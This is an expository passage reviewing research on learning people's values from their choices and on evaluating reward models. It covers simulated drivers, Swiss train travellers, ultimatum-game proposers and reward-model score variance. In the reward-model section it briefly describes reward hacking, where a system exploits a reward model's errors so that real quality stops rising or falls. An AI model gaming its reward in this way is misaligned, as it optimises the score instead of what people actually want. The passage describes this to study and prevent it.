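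Weights are also hard to identify if two values usually go together. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated drivers on part of Shanghai's road network who cared about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). One driver's true weights on these values, in that order, were 0, 0.33 and 0.67. The learner estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, which produced the same routes, apart from ties. Roads that save time in this network also tend to save fuel, so weight can shift between efficiency and sustainability without changing the best route. Drivers who ignored fuel and drivers who weighted all three values equally had almost the same average fuel use, comfort and travel time.

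The estimated weights gave the wrong preference for 5% of random pairs of routes. The random pairs included many routes that no driver would choose, but they all came from the same network, so faster routes still tended to use less fuel. The error could be much larger in a city where the fastest roads use the most fuel.

In another simulation, firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at any cost, and the learner recovered their weights almost exactly. Both simulations were easier than real use because the simulated people decided only by weighted sums, and the learner had their complete decision rules instead of a sample of their choices. The learner also had 7,000 to 10,000 comparisons for each value to learn the grounding from, all labeled with exactly how much better one option was.

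### Values inferred from real train journeys

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, used real choices. In their data, 388 train travellers in Switzerland each chose between two journeys nine times. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and time between trains. The learner sorted the travellers into groups and estimated one set of weights per group for time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The researchers scored the result with three measures:

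- Coherence is the share of judgments about single values, such as "this journey is more comfortable", that the grounding reproduces.
- Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's weights predict correctly, averaged over people.
- Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups' weights disagree. A value near 0 means that at least one group is unnecessary.

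The researchers judged which journeys were more comfortable from the journeys' features, without asking the travellers. They counted a journey with fewer changes and more frequent trains as more comfortable. A coherence of 1 therefore shows that the learner reproduced the researchers' definitions, but not that travellers share them.

| Model | Choices predicted | Weights on time, cost, comfort | Coherence for time, cost, comfort |
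|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 80.7% | 0, 0, 0.99 | 1, 1, 1 |
| One group, coherence enforced less strictly | 89.5% | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Three groups | 84.5% | different for each group | 1, 1, 1 |
| No values, one score for each journey | 96.4% | none | about 0.5 or lower |

The two one-group models use the same people's choices, but one gives comfort nearly all the weight and the other gives it half. The model that predicts better departs further from what the values are meant to mean, so accuracy can't settle which weights are right. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that the very high weight on comfort comes from a gap in its definition. In the 28% of comparisons where neither journey was better on both changes and frequency, the definition didn't limit how the learner scored comfort. The weight on comfort may therefore include the effect of other reasons for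 people's choices.

With three groups, about 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 about time and 38 about cost. The weights of the two most similar groups favoured different options in 43% of choices. The three-group model got about one more choice right for every three people than the single-group model did. Part of this gain is automatic, because the learner put each person in whichever group best fitted their nine choices, and the researchers then scored it on those same choices. They report no test on held-back choices for any of these models, so memorisation may also explain some of the 96.4% scored by the model without values.

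Trip purpose is better evidence for the groups because the learner didn't have this information. In the group that cared about time, 23% of people were travelling on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the group that cared about cost, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall.

### Choosing questions that separate the explanations

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, measured how often behaviour leaves a person's values ambiguous. They simulated people playing the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Two hidden numbers represented how much each simulated proposer valued wealth over fairness and how much they followed their own values instead of the norm, the researchers'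 term for what responders seemed to expect.

For example, a proposer who demands 600 out of 1,000 might have values that call for 600 and ignore what responders expect. Or the proposer's values might call for 700 while responders expect a demand of 500, and the proposer meets them halfway. The two explanations predict different demands only if expectations change. If responders come to expect a demand of 400, a proposer who ignores expectations still demands 600, while one who meets responders halfway demands 550.

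After ten rounds, the estimates reproduced the proposers' demands almost perfectly, with a typical error of 0.08 on a scale of 1,000. But in only 57.4% of cases did a single pair of hidden numbers fit best. The researchers tried two ways of reducing the ambiguity:

| Method | Extra interactions, on average | Cases with a single best fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.4% |
| Play on, with responses that widen the range the proposer has seen | 8.2 | 86.7% |
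| Ask what the proposer would demand if an earlier response had been the opposite | 1.8 | 83.5% |

For each hypothetical question, the method picked the earlier round that, if reversed, would create expectations least like any already seen. This made each question far more informative than another round of play. But real people might find such questions hard to answer, and the simulated people always answered correctly. The method also used the exact formula by which the simulated people decided. Even then, a single best fit isn't necessarily the right one, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues don't report how close the estimates were to the true hidden numbers.

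A tester can choose questions for Ruth in the same way. After she picks A over B, her weight on privacy lies between 1/3 and 1. Asking her to choose between one option scoring 2 and 1 and another scoring 1 and 3 would halve this range, because their totals are equal at a weight of 2/3, the midpoint. A pair with equal totals at 0.2, which is already ruled out, would add nothing. Since people sometimes answer inconsistently, a sensible tester would confirm an important answer with a similar question before ruling out half the range.

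### When predictions train a system

Developers can also use predicted preferences to train a system. The system produces outputs, the predictor scores them, and training makes outputs with high scores more likely. A predictor used this way to train a language model is called a reward model. Training can lead the system to produce outputs unlike any that the tester checked.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this can matter. They simulated 15 firefighters with five different sets of weights and compared three ways of learning their values. They then trained systems on the learned scores and measured their hypervolume, which is larger when the systems achieve better combinations of the values. Training on the true scores gave a hypervolume of 40.5.

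| Method | Held-back comparisons predicted | Hypervolume after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of comparisons | 91.5% | 0 |
| Existing method that asks during training | 92.2% | 35.4 |
| New method that asks during training | 96.8% | 39.0 |

The predictors in the first two rows are almost equally accurate, but the system trained on the fixed comparisons was useless. Its predictor had learned scores that were inaccurate in the situations the system got into. With the other methods, the simulated people kept comparing behaviour that the system produced during training. The new method also correctly predicted 90.8% of held-back comparisons in a driving simulation with 28 people.

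### Why training needs variation in the scores

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy is not enough. Most tests of reward models measure the share of output pairs that the model ranks correctly. But the usual training methods also depend on the size of the differences between scores. The further an output's score is above the average for the outputs the system is likely to produce, the more these methods raise that output's probability. If all those outputs have nearly the same score, training hardly changes the system.

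Suppose a system is equally likely to give any of three replies, and three reward models score them:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Pairs in the right order | Standard deviation of scores | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real preference | −1 | 0 | 1 | | 0.82 | |
| Exact model | −1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.82 | 0 |
| Compressed model | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.008 | 0.47 |
| Reversed model | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0% | 0.82 | 0.94 |

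The exact and compressed models rank the replies equally well, but the compressed model's initial push towards reply 3 is a hundredth as strong as the exact model's. The reversed model's push is as strong as the exact model's, but it is towards the worst reply.

The table also shows that variation in scores (the spread of the predictions themselves) differs from the PSD. A designer wants a low PSD, but wants the scores to vary wherever people's preferences do.

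Multiplying the compressed scores by 100 would fix the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even then, the best reward model depends on the system it trains, because a model can separate outputs well in general but barely separate the ones that system produces. For instance, a model that mainly detects spelling mistakes would give varied scores to a careless writer's drafts but nearly equal scores to a careful writer's.

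They proved that the minimum time needed for a given improvement grows in proportion to 1 divided by the cube root of the average variance of the scores. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the model is. They also proved that a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train a system quickly if it gives one really good output a much higher score than the rest. That proof assumes a simplified system with a separate adjustable number for each output.

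Their main experiment used another reward model in place of human preferences. They used six reward models to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One reward model ranked every pair correctly, but they had deliberately compressed its scores to a variance of 0.11. The other five ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly, and their scores had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. The perfectly accurate reward model improved the outputs much more slowly than less accurate ones.

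| Property of the reward model | Correlation with real improvement after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on a standard set of outputs | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The table doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because it covers only six models and the deliberately compressed one helps make the correlations with accuracy negative. Accuracy matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate model, real improvement levels off sooner and can reverse as the system exploits the model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the most varied scores produced the largest rise in its own scores but not the largest real improvement, because it was inaccurate.

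Variation matters less if a system only generates several outputs and picks the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice in that case, because only the order of the scores matters. The compressed model would fail in another way if used for norms, because with cut-offs at −0.25 and 0.25, none of its predictions would lead to a norm.

### Which tests carry over

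Testers still need held-back answers, intervals based on resampling people, simple baselines, repeated questions and separate results for different groups. A useful baseline for inferred values gives everyone the same weights, and one for a reward model ranks outputs by what most people prefer.

The APD is less useful for testing predictors used to infer values or train a system. A low APD on familiar choices doesn't show that the weights behind those choices are right. In training, only the differences between outputs' scores matter, so adding 0.3 to every score changes nothing, although the same offset would make a device's norms too permissive.

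| Purpose | Test to add | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring values | Ask people to compare options on each value separately | The grounding contradicts their judgments |
| Inferring values | Fit the weights several times with different settings | Similar accuracy but different weights |
| Inferring values | Hold back choices in which values that usually go together conflict | Accuracy falls sharply |
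| Training a system | Measure accuracy on the system's own outputs | Accuracy is much lower than on standard outputs |
| Training a system | Measure how much scores vary between outputs for the same prompt | Scores are nearly equal where people have clear preferences |
| Training a system | Have people rate new outputs throughout training | Predicted scores rise while people's ratings fall |
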